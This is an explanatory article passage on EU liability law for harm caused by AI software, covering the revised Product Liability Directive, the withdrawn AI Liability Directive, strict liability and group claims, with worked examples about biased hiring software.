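An explanation can help a person correct a mistake, but it does not compensate her for the loss. To get damages, she usually has to prove that the company did something wrong or sold a defective product, and that this caused her a loss.

Suppose 200 people over 50 apply for jobs at a company. Without age bias, ten of them would have got an interview, but bias in the company's software reduces this to six. Four people missed out on an interview because of the bias, but 194 were rejected, so each of those rejected has only about a 2% chance (4 ÷ 194) of being one of the four. Even with perfect evidence of the bias, a typical rejected applicant could not show that she would probably have got an interview without it.

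Real claimants have much less evidence. The company holds the records, may have updated the model since, and can argue that an employee made the decision. Hiring an expert who can examine the software may cost more than the claim is worth.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

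- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.
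- The manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or that develops as the software learns.

The company can still rebut these presumptions. Wachter adds that the evidence it discloses may be too technical for claimants to use, because the directive does not require it to be understandable to non-experts.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm.

| Example | Covered? |
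|---|---|
| Faulty software gives a patient a dangerous dose | Yes, as personal injury |
| A defective app causes a medically recognised depression | Yes, as psychological injury |
| A faulty update deletes family photos | Yes, as loss of private data |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses income | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A score discriminates against a tenant | No |
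| A system reveals private information | No, if there is no other damage |

Most decisions about jobs, loans and housing therefore fall outside it. The teenager might have a claim if she developed an eating disorder, but she would have to persuade a court that the feed was defective and had caused her illness. The patient might also have a claim if she went home too early and broke her hip. The software company could reply that the insurer had misused a planning tool, or that she might have fallen in the nursing home anyway.

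Few Europeans bring product liability cases. Wachter cites Commission estimates of 209 to 452 a year across the EU, or at most about one per million people. Compensation ranged from €20,000 to €1.5 million for a death and from €1,500 to €700,000 for personal injury. The revised directive removes a €500 threshold for property damage, which may encourage some smaller claims.

### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

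In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who brought fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Technology companies had opposed the directive, and the Commission had begun to prioritize simpler rules and competitiveness. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the directive, objected that the withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies.

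The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped fewer people than its name suggests. Wachter points out that it did not cover decisions in which a person took part, and claimants would still have had to prove fault. Without it, claimants depend on the liability laws of the 27 member states, which differ. Hacker and colleagues note that these laws already require organisations to take reasonable care when they use AI, and can cover harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination.

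### The case for and against strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was not at fault. Wachter recommends strict liability, with a lighter burden of proof than in the new directive. The company chose to use the software, profits from it and can insure against mistakes, while the victim usually can't inspect it. Strict liability also gives the company a good reason to test its software thoroughly.

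Companies and their supporters fear that unlimited compensation claims would deter firms, especially small ones, from offering useful AI. It is also hard to decide what counts as a mistake. A bank whose model predicts defaults well on average will still refuse loans to some people who would have repaid. If it had to compensate all of them, it might go back to using clerks who make more mistakes.

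Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, is much easier to justify for physical injuries, because everyone can agree that a broken hip is harm. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. For refusals of jobs and loans, it would be better to reverse the burden of proof. The company would then have to show that it had tested its software and treated the applicant properly, but would not have to pay for every wrong prediction.

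### Group claims

A group claim would help the 194 rejected applicants, because a court would not have to identify the four who lost an interview. Suppose 500 employers used the same software with the same result, and each lost interview was worth €2,000. The total loss would be 2,000 interviews, or €4 million, which is enough to pay for experts. But dividing that sum among all 97,000 rejected applications would give only about €41 for each.

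Critics of group lawsuits argue that lawyers and the investors who fund the cases take too much of the money, and that companies may settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. Members of a group may also have too little in common to sue together, as Workday argues about the applicants suing it. EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, but job applicants might not count as consumers.

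Wachter suggests that courts or regulators should be able to order a redesign, an outside audit or a temporary ban. Such an order could be worth more to the rejected applicants than €41, since many will probably apply again to employers that use the same software.
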